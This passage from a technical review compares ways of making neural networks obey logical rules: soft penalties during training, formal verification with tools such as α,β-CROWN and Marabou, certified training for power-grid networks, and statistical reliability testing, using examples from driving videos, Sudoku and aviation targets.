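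Results for the score floor were better still. On the networks trained with STL or QLL, Marabou found no counterexample for any of the images it checked. It proved the rule for 93.4% of the digits and 99.0% of the clothing images, and ran out of time on the rest. For networks trained without the rule, it proved 2.0% and 0.0%. The improvement is useful to a developer who plans to verify a network, but the rule is easy to satisfy. It sets a minimum score for the true label and no maximum for the others, so a network can obey it and still misclassify the image.

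On the top-digit rule, which closes that loophole, QLL averaged only 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points between seeds. DL2 averaged 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6, roughly what would result if one network in five reached 50% and the other four were close to zero. Training twice with the same recipe can evidently produce one network that mostly passes verification and another that mostly fails. A certificate therefore has to rest on tests or proofs for the network that will be used, not on average results for the training method.

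The proved share also depends on the size of the cube. Halving it raised the share for DL2 on clothing/footwear from 31.0% to 85.6%. Which figure is relevant depends on which image alterations are likely in use.

Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative and warn that the models, datasets and rules are too small and simple to represent real applications. They also designed the winning logic. They did not tune each logic separately, which is fair in one sense, but DL2 or the fuzzy logics might do better with their own settings.

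### Driving videos

The evidence from the driving dataset is older, but it comes from networks of a more realistic size. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video networks for ROAD-R on recordings of about eight minutes each. Every annotated box obeyed all 243 rules, because the team had kept only rules that the annotations never broke. Yet more than 90% of the networks' predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, and 99% did at 0.9. In their 2023 manifesto, they give the minimum over all thresholds as 89%. All six networks broke the red/green rule on some frames. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring fewer violations, as one of the more accurate networks broke more rules per prediction than a less accurate one.

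The 90% includes predictions with missing labels as well as contradictory ones. Most of the rules forbid two labels from appearing together, but two rules require labels to be present. Every box must contain some agent, such as a car or a pedestrian, and every agent except a traffic light must have a location. A box with no reported labels breaks exactly these two rules. In the experiment, most predictions broke roughly two rules, and the share of predictions with a violation was highest at a high threshold, where networks report few labels. So a large part of the 90% probably consists of boxes with missing labels. Missing labels can also be dangerous, but they are a different kind of failure from contradictory labels, such as a traffic light labeled both red and green.

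Giunchiglia and colleagues then added penalties based on product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, with weights of 1, 10 and 100. None significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. This is the most discouraging result in the literature for soft enforcement, though it concerns the same fuzzy logics that did badly in the later experiments on small networks.

The penalties improved detection, which is usually scored by mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a network finds the right boxes and labels them correctly. For the most accurate of the six networks, the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it from 30.78 to 31.78. Across the six networks and two standards for how closely a box must fit, the best penalty beat the plain network in 11 of 12 comparisons. The heaviest weight never gave the best score. Some of the penalties' advantage comes from selection,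 because each comparison set the best of nine penalty settings (three logics with three weights each) against a single plain network.

Later work on the same data gives more evidence that rules can improve accuracy. The standard way of computing the penalty needed too much memory to handle more than 40 rules on one graphics card, so Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used a method that needed less memory and trained on all 243. When only 20% of the training data had labels, the Gödel penalty raised the score from 26.81 to 30.76. When all of it had labels, the Gödel penalty lowered the score by 1.23 points, while the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it by 1.03. The product penalty made little difference however much of the data was labelled. Rules seem to be most useful as a replacement for missing data, since they carry information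 that the network would otherwise have to get from examples.

But a better detection score is not evidence of fewer violations, as the earlier experiment on this dataset showed. Averaging can also hide individual violations, and Stoian and colleagues average over 243 rules and about 67,000 candidate boxes. At their weight of 10, one box that completely breaks one rule adds less than one millionth to the loss.

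Cleaner data would not solve this problem. The annotations in ROAD-R obeyed all of its rules, but the networks trained on them still broke them. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024) describes a larger successor dataset, recorded in four American cities, in which software checked every annotation against 251 rules, but this does not guarantee that networks trained on it will obey those rules.

### Rules about small differences

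The digit and driving-video networks classify what they see. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) measures how often networks that generate data obey soft rules. These were generative adversarial networks, in which a generator invents records and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The data were tables of measurements, such as the properties of molecules. In one dataset, a molecule's internal energy at absolute zero must be lower than its internal energy at room temperature, which must be lower than its enthalpy, another measure of energy.

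The generated molecules satisfied these orderings 49% of the time with no rule in training and 58% of the time with a soft rule in the generator's loss. On a second chemical dataset, the soft rule raised the figure from 53% to 59%. Both soft-rule results are only a little better than a coin toss. Passing the rule's score to the discriminator as an extra input lowered satisfaction to 14% on the first dataset and 29% on the second.

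The cause is again a penalty with no usable gradient, but this time the flat region includes outputs that badly break the rule. The energies vary enormously between molecules, while the gap between the two energies of one molecule is tiny. In the first dataset, the energies vary at least 30,000 times as much as the gaps. The penalty depends on an S-shaped function of the gap, which is steep only near zero. If the two energies are in the wrong order by 20 times the width of the steep part, the slope is about 100 million times smaller than at the centre. Upreti and Belle prove that the share of records with a usable slope shrinks in proportion to the ratio of energy variation to gap variation. When that ratio is small, this obstacle disappears and soft rules are much more likely to work.

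Soft enforcement doesn't work for exact equalities. For example, a flight's actual departure time should equal its scheduled time plus the delay, but a generator whose outputs spread continuously over a range satisfies this rule exactly with probability zero. The violation rate stays at 100%, however heavy the penalty, unless the rule allows small errors.

When the higher energy was computed as the lower one plus a positive amount, the orderings held in every record. Another form of hard enforcement, a layer that moves each invalid value to the nearest permitted one, also satisfied the orderings in every record, but it left almost every molecule with an energy gap close to zero, unlike real molecules.

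### Harder inputs than in training

All these results come from inputs that resemble the training data. Sudoku is a cleaner test of what happens when the inputs change, because the rules stay fixed while the puzzles get harder. It also makes violations easy to count. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so any other completed grid that keeps the given digits must break a rule.

The Sudoku networks learned the rules from solved puzzles, without a logical penalty for breaking them, so their failures are evidence about learning from data and only indirectly about soft enforcement. SATNet's fall to 3.2%, mentioned earlier, is the extreme case. A newer network called AKOrN, whose artificial neurons behave like coupled oscillators, does far better. According to *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), it solved all 1,000 test puzzles similar to its training data and 89.5% of puzzles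 with 17 to 34 given digits.

The perfect score is compatible with a small failure rate, since a network that fails on 0.3% of puzzles has about a one-in-twenty chance of solving 1,000 in a row. On the harder puzzles, AKOrN fails about one time in ten, and Kong and colleagues point out that even this rate requires 4,096 attempts per puzzle and a vote among the results. AKOrN improves when it runs for more steps than it did in training, so some of the accuracy lost under distribution shift can be recovered with more computation.

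Supplying the rules does not always make a system robust. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary networks with systems in which a network passes its readings to a fixed logic program. The program helped most on tasks with known arithmetic, such as adding several handwritten digits, but it did not always help. Some of the combined systems had learned a shortcut, reaching the right answer through wrong intermediate readings. These were about as accurate on ordinary inputs as the systems they were compared with, but more vulnerable to attack.

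## The case for proving the rule after training

Soft enforcement works with almost any architecture and can handle rules that link the output to the input, but it doesn't guarantee that the network obeys them. Formal verification can prove that a network obeys a rule, but it can't repair one that doesn't. Some researchers therefore want to combine the two, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Their group includes Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who works on languages for writing rules, and Guy Katz, who built Reluplex with Clark Barrett and others. A team around Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois develops α,β-CROWN, one of the leading verifiers.

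The case for proving a rule after training starts from the observation that networks can't learn some rules from examples alone. Robustness, for instance, requires that a small change to an input changes the output only slightly. The rule covers every input near a training image, and the dataset contains almost none of those inputs. Somebody has to write the rule down, and developers can then use the same statement to train the network and to check it. Cordeiro and colleagues call training with a differentiable logic the weakest form of property-based training, and rely on a verifier to guarantee that the network obeys the rule.

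### Training, verifying and retraining

The developer trains the network with the penalty and then runs the verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developer can add that input to the training data or give the rule more weight, then retrain. If the verifier runs out of time, the developer can allow more time, shrink the network or train it in a way that makes proofs easier. Retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply.

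Nothing ensures that this loop ends. Some solvers tolerate small numerical errors and return counterexamples that are not real. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Hard Constraints* that this leads to extra rounds of training. The loop can also end with a network that follows the rule but is too inaccurate to be useful. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan trained networks on German traffic signs with the rule that the total probability of a group of related signs, such as all speed limits, must be very high or very low. With Gödel logic, the rule held in 99% of cases instead of 22%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 35%. A proof of the rule would be just as valid for the less accurate network, so developers have to report accuracy alongside the proof.

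The loop also depends on the penalty and the verifier's query encoding the same rule. Most verifiers read queries in a format called VNN-LIB, which until this year had no variables for whole images. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a one-line robustness rule that takes a couple of thousand lines in this format. The developer also has to negate the rule by hand, because the verifier searches for an input that breaks it. If someone else writes the training penalty, the two versions can easily differ, and researchers have found differences even for simple robustness rules.

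Komendantskaya and others designed the Vehicle language to prevent this. The developer writes the rule once, and *Vehicle* (2024) describes how a compiler turns it into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for Agda, a program for writing computer-checked proofs. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) presents the algorithm that generates the queries. This algorithm also handles rules about several networks or several uses of the same one.

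### From the network to the car

A rule about a network is rarely the end goal. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the step from the rule to that goal with a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s₂ and the previous reading s₁, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change in velocity, c. The rule requires c + 2s₂ − s₁ to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

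This looks arbitrary until one works out where the car goes next. Let p₁ and p₂ be its last two positions. In the next step it moves as far as it did in the last one, p₂ − p₁, plus the change of velocity and the shift in the wind. Its next position is therefore

p₃ = 2p₂ − p₁ + c + wind shift.

Replacing the positions with the sensor readings introduces an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the network obeys its rule, p₃ is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 units from the middle. The next reading is then within 3.25 units of the middle, so the rule applies again at the next step and at every later step. If the road extends 3 units to each side and the car starts at rest in the middle, it never leaves the road.

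The argument about the car assumes nothing about the network except that it obeys the rule. A verifier proves that the network obeys the rule, a person proves in a theorem prover that any controller obeying the rule keeps the car on the road, and Vehicle ensures that both proofs concern the same statement. After retraining, only the verifier has to run again. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the proof in four theorem provers. In one of them, Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unlimited time. Tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited period.

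### How a verifier proves a rule

A very small network can show the main techniques. Let y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU (the rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero, and let x lie between 0 and 1. The rule is y ≤ 0.5. Here y is clearly always zero, but in a real network each term would be a sum over hundreds of units, and nobody could see at a glance that they cancel.

*Interval bound propagation* computes lower and upper bounds on each quantity in the network, layer by layer. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference, y, between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the method treats the two terms as independent even though both depend on x. The method doesn't produce a counterexample either, so the result is "unknown".

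Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. For x between 0 and 0.5, both terms lie between 0 and 0.5, so y is at most 0.5. The same bound holds for x between 0.5 and 1, where both terms lie between 0.5 and 1. Proving y ≤ 0.1 this way takes ten pieces, and no number of pieces is enough to prove y ≤ 0, because each piece has some width. Splitting every input into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes for a network with five inputs and 10^784 for one that takes a 28 by 28 image.

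*Linear bound propagation* uses straight lines in place of fixed numbers, so it keeps track of x. For x between 0 and 1 this is trivial, because ReLU(x) is simply x and y = x − x = 0. Let x now range from −1 to 1, so that each unit can be on or off. ReLU(x) then lies below the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and above any line αx with α between 0 and 1. It follows that

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx.

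With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, it equals 0.5 for every x, which proves the rule without any splitting. The basic method, CROWN, picks such slopes by a fixed recipe, while its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient descent (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*).

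Suppose the rule is y ≤ 0.1 instead. No choice of α proves this, so the verifier splits again, this time by whether the first unit is on or off. Both terms equal x when x ≥ 0 and equal 0 when x ≤ 0, so y = 0 in either case. *Branch and bound* applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes a quick bound for each case, drops the cases where the bound proves the rule, and keeps splitting the others until it has proved the rule in every case or found a counterexample. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so the search always ends given enough time. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for adjustable multipliers that build the conditions of each split into the bounds.

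Older verifiers give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer encoding describes h = ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1, with a variable b that must be 0 or 1 and four inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ b and h ≤ x + 1 − b. These force h to equal x when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0. The solver then maximizes y. If it first lets b take fractional values, the highest possible h is (x + 1)/2, the upper line from before. SMT solvers such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou, which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic, instead search for an input that satisfies the network's equations but violates the rule.

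### Why no known verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by encoding logical puzzles as networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

equals 1 if this clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up these values for all the clauses, and the sum reaches the number of clauses only if every clause is true.

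Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, such as 0.3, which have no meaning in the puzzle. A second output therefore adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs x. For x between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. The rule to verify is "the first output is below the number of clauses, or the second is above zero". An input breaks this rule exactly when it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

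Anyone who knows which units are on for a violating input can confirm the violation quickly, because only linear arithmetic remains. Finding the right combination of units is the hard part. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and developers can train networks that are much easier to verify than these puzzles.

### Training on the proven bound

*Certified training* lowers an upper bound on the penalty, computed by one of the bounding methods above, rather than the worst penalty that an attack finds. These methods compute the bound from the weights with simple arithmetic, so an optimiser can follow the bound's gradient.

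If the limit reaches zero over a whole region, the rule holds throughout the region and needs no separate proof. Kong, Escobar and colleagues prove this kind of result for networks that must satisfy a set of inequalities. They divide the region into cells, compute a bound for each cell, and add up the amounts by which the bounds break the inequalities. This total is the loss, and when it is exactly zero, every inequality holds throughout the region. They also show that if a network satisfies the inequalities by a margin, the loss falls to zero as the cells shrink. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and their method was practical only up to about five inputs.

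Giraud and colleagues applied certified training to much larger problems. Power grid operators must find the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages, currents and generator output within limits. A neural network can estimate a solution thousands of times faster than a conventional solver, but its solution may exceed the limits. Giraud and colleagues trained networks for grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect, and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. One type of network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which all the other quantities can be calculated. During training, they used CROWN to compute an upper bound on the violation of each limit over all permitted loads, and added the average of these bounds to the loss.

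After training, they ran the stronger verifier α,β-CROWN with a binary search. Whenever it proved that no violation exceeds some level, they tested a lower one. The lowest level proved is a ceiling on the violation. For the voltage network on the 793-bus grid, the table compares these ceilings with the largest violations found in 5,000 test cases. Both are in multiples of a reference value.

| Limit | Largest in tests, ordinary training | Largest in tests, certified training | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, certified training |
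|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active generator power | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |
| Reactive generator power | 0.39 | 0.54 | 3,559 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as a large reduction in worst-case violations, but only the upper bound fell. The true worst voltage violation is between 0.01 and 53.0 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the certified one. These ranges overlap, and the certified network did slightly worse in the tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how tightly the verifier can bound each network. The tighter bound is still valuable, because a bound of 53 times the normal voltage is useless to a grid operator, while 0.35 at least rules out the most absurd outputs. But it does not establish compliance, and Giraud and colleagues concede that it may still be too high for wide use.

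Some networks provably complied in full. On the 57-bus grid, certified training lowered the proven upper limit on line-current violations from 10.96 to zero. A second type of network, which predicts generator settings directly, provably kept all generator voltages within limits on the 118-bus grid. The drawbacks were moderate. On the largest grid, training the voltage network took 28 hours instead of 20, and the match between predicted and actual active power demand at individual buses fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

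### When a logic program follows the network

Some systems pass the network's outputs to a program that reasons about them, and the proof then has to cover both. In an example from Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, one network looks at a dashcam image and estimates the probability r of a red light and the probability c of a car in front. Another estimates the probability b that the car should brake rather than accelerate. The rule is to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. It holds if the car brakes, or if it accelerates with neither of them present, so its probability is

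b + (1 − b)(1 − r)(1 − c).

A circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications computes this expression. Manginas and colleagues attach the circuit to the networks as if it were a few more layers and run a standard verifier on the combined network.

Suppose small changes to the image can move b between 0.6 and 0.9, and r and c between 0.3 and 0.4. The expression is linear in each variable separately, so its minimum and maximum occur where every variable is at one end of its interval. Checking all eight combinations of endpoints gives a lowest probability of 0.744 and a highest of 0.949. If a verifier instead passes intervals through the circuit step by step and treats "accelerate" as a separate output between 0.1 and 0.4, it gets a range of 0.636 to 1.096. This range contains the true one, but its upper bound is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

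With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. For a complicated rule, even one combination can be hard to evaluate, because it requires a weighted count of all the situations in which the rule holds. Manginas and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP^#P-hard. #P refers to counting problems, and NP^#P contains searches in which checking a single candidate may require such a count. Compiling the rule into a circuit in advance removes the repeated counting but not the search.

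They measured how much the looser bounds reduced the share of cases proved on sums of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.001 per pixel. For sums of two digits, the exact and step-by-step treatments of the circuit both proved 90.6% of cases. For five digits, the exact treatment proved 78.3% and the step-by-step treatment proved 76.7%. With changes of up to 0.01, the exact treatment did not finish any five-digit case in 72 hours. Marabou took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

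Manginas and colleagues split 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R driving videos into training and test sets. The method needed less than a tenth of a second per frame and succeeded on 96.8% of the test frames for changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001 and none for 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so even the largest of these changes is invisible. The failures at 0.001 don't show that the networks broke the rule, since loose bounds can also prevent a proof. Manginas and colleagues used plain intervals and expect certified training to help considerably.

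The property they proved is also too weak to exclude violations of the rule. They count a frame as safe if the probability of the rule stays above 0.5. When r = 0.6, c = 0.1 and b = 0.45, that probability is about 0.65, yet at a threshold of 0.5 the system reports a red light and accelerates. To exclude such violations for this rule, they would have to prove that the probability stays above 0.75.

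### Network size and time limits

Verification is usually criticised for not scaling, and the best evidence on this comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on a shared set of problems. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant.

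The number of parameters appears to be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the type of layers and the size of the input region also matter. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems concern it, and some of those allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The α,β-CROWN team made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly on a standard ten-class task.

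Success rates from the competition would not apply to ordinary images either. For some image benchmarks, the α,β-CROWN team removed the problems that plain CROWN could solve, and for the transformers they also removed those where an attack found a counterexample. The remaining problems are meant to distinguish good verifiers from very good ones.

Supporters of verification can reply that many safety-critical networks are small. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components, with rules such as "if these sensor values lie in this range, the estimate must lie in that one". The networks for the 793-bus grid have three hidden layers of at most 250 units. This reply is convincing for controllers and estimators that use a modest number of measurements, but much less so for networks that process camera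 images. Manginas and colleagues verified two six-layer networks with four yes/no labels in total, a much simpler task than verifying a detector that finds every object in a video and assigns it any of 41 labels.

### Small neighbourhoods and rules about pixels

Proofs for image networks usually cover only the small cubes around stored images described earlier. The next camera frame will almost certainly lie outside all of them, because ordinary changes in light and position alter many pixels by more than the permitted amount. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan state that such point-by-point proofs guarantee nothing about unseen data. For example, the competition's traffic-sign benchmark has 45 problems, made from three images for each of three networks and five cube sizes, so solving all of them would prove something about only nine images and their near copies.

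Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that these cubes are only a stand-in for the inputs that the network will meet in use. Because the red/green rule mentions only the outputs, a developer could instead ask a verifier to prove it for every possible array of pixels. But nearly all of these arrays look like television static, and a counterexample made of static would refute the claim but matter little to people in the car.

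The difficulty largely disappears when a network has few inputs. The crosswind rule covers every pair of readings in its range, and the power-flow bounds cover every permitted combination of loads. Early work on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs, had the same advantage.

For cameras, some researchers reduce the number of inputs by training a generator, a network that turns a few numbers into an image, and attaching it to the network under test. In one competition benchmark, the combined network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A rule can then refer to positions and angles instead of pixels, and a verifier can check it for whole ranges of them. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator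 never produces images of wet tarmac at dusk, the proof does not apply to those conditions. Someone also has to show by other means that the generated images resemble real ones closely enough.

### From the verified network to the one that runs

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't store enough digits. So (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The result of a sum depends on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the graphics card, the software version or how the computer divides the work.

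Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an adversary can exploit them. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work by Jia and Rinard, who searched for inputs that break a "proven" rule when the network runs in ordinary computer arithmetic, and by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with backdoors that a verifier misses if it ignores rounding. ONNX, the file format that verifiers read, does not fix the order of operations. Developers must also convert their networks into this format, and nobody verifies that step.

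Rounding also affected how the competition judged results. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a rule, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues report that since 2026 a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly, and a fixed version of the software computes the output. If the output breaks the rule only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for having proved the rule. They admit that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software.

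Developers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter rule. If the rounding error in y is provably below 0.001, a proof of y ≤ 0.499 in exact arithmetic guarantees y ≤ 0.5 on the real machine. But they need a valid bound on the error, which depends on the hardware and software in use. The team behind PyRAT, which came third in 2026, says its tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Networks that use only integers avoid part of the problem but need different verification methods.

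The verifier can also contain mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer, fifteen times what it awards for a correct one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a rule holds on the basis of sampled outputs, and its developer calls these results unsound. A certificate should not depend on trust in thousands of lines of code written for speed. Marabou can therefore write out its proof for a much simpler program to check. Researchers have built such a checker in Imandra with exact arithmetic, giving up considerable speed. It can confirm that the proof is correct for the network as a mathematical function, but not that the software in the car computes that function.

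## The case for bounding how often the rule is broken

Tyres burst and sensors fail, but engineers still build cars with them because they know roughly how often this happens and can show that it is rare enough. Someone who takes the same view of neural networks will ask for evidence that a network breaks the red/green rule less often than a stated rate, rather than proof that it never does.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that it is unreasonable to quantify every other risk of a system but exempt the software. They also defend very strict targets. The most often quoted target for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

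A rate is also easier to investigate than a universal claim, at least for large networks, because testing only requires running the network, while verification requires analysing its weights. Testing works with any architecture, includes the rounding errors of the real machine, and can use ordinary camera frames. For rules like red/green, the frames don't even need labels. Rules that link the output to the input take more work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, testers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to find out whether it needed to brake.

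### What a clean test shows

Suppose a network breaks a rule with probability p on each of n independent test inputs. The chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If p were above 3/n, a clean test would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of happening. A tester who sees no violation can state, with 95% confidence, that

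p < 3/n.

Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no violations. If one violation turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% measures how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass. It is not the probability that the network is good. The difference matters when developers keep retraining until a network passes. If they produce 20 networks that each break the rule on 1 frame in 10,000, and test each on 30,000 fresh frames, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass with no violations. A certificate based on that one test would overstate the evidence.

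Assuming independence is a bigger problem for video. At 30 frames a second, 30,000 frames last less than 17 minutes. If the car spends 20 seconds at each traffic light, they show only 50 lights, and the frames from one light are nearly identical. In the worst case, the network gets either every frame of a light right or every frame wrong. The developer then has only 50 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% of lights. Salako and Muhammad call independence at best an approximation for successive decisions by a driving system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption and adds a second unknown, the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed.

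### One failure in a billion hours

By the same bound, showing that a system meets the airliner target of less than one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) examined whether developers could avoid such long tests. Its target was slightly stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

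Developers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the later faults are so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where each gain in the average time between failures took proportionally more testing than the last.

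Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can expect to see a failure in only 16 days at the target failure rate. They dismiss this exception for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Modern hardware weakens that part of their argument. For a network that handles ten inputs a second, one violation per billion hours is one in 36 trillion inputs, so the 3/n bound requires 108 trillion clean tests. A data centre that processed a million inputs a second would finish in about three and a half years, which is expensive but no longer absurd. It is harder to obtain 108 trillion independent inputs like those met in use, since recording them at ten a second would take 340,000 years. Most would have to come from a simulator, so the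 result would bound the violation rate in the simulator rather than in real use. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, and driven a little over 20 million on real roads.

### Adding what people knew before the test

The 3/n bound doesn't use anything the developer knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge by describing the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps little when someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After 1,000 hours without a failure, such a person should expect an even chance of another 1,000 without one. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, they would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours.

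A more confident prior would give a better result, but a developer can rarely justify a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, assuming only that the assessor can support one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most ε". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

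If the test is clean and the claim is that the rate is at most p, with p greater than ε, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts the stated confidence θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. Each clean test makes the second possibility slightly less credible. The assessor reaches 95% confidence after about

n = log(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

clean tests. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatalities per mile than human drivers. The classical bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than humans needs 69 million, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

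This table shows the formula applied to a claim of at most one failure per billion hours. The method needs a prior for this claim, which here is the statement that the rate is at most one failure per 100 billion hours.

| Prior confidence | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion | 590,000 |
| 50% | 3.0 billion | 340,000 |
| 90% | 750 million | 86,000 |
| 94.9% | 21 million | 2,400 |
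| 94.995% | 1.1 million | 120 |

A thousand vehicles could complete the last test in about six weeks, but the test would raise the assessor's confidence only from 94.995% to 95%, so practically all of the assurance would come from the prior. The method also can't support any bound below ε, however long the test.

So the reply to the 1993 papers works for moderate targets but hardly works for extreme ones unless the assessor has very strong evidence from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable, but the evidence would mainly be about the whole vehicle. A proof that the network obeys the rule on most of its inputs would be more direct evidence about the network.

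A development method's good track record is limited evidence that its next system will meet its target. If the method has produced ten systems that all met their target, and the assessor started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 (about 92%) that the next one will too. But the assessor would first have to know that the ten earlier systems met a target of one in a billion, which is as hard to show for them as for the new one. The record is even weaker evidence for neural networks, given how much the digit networks varied between training runs.

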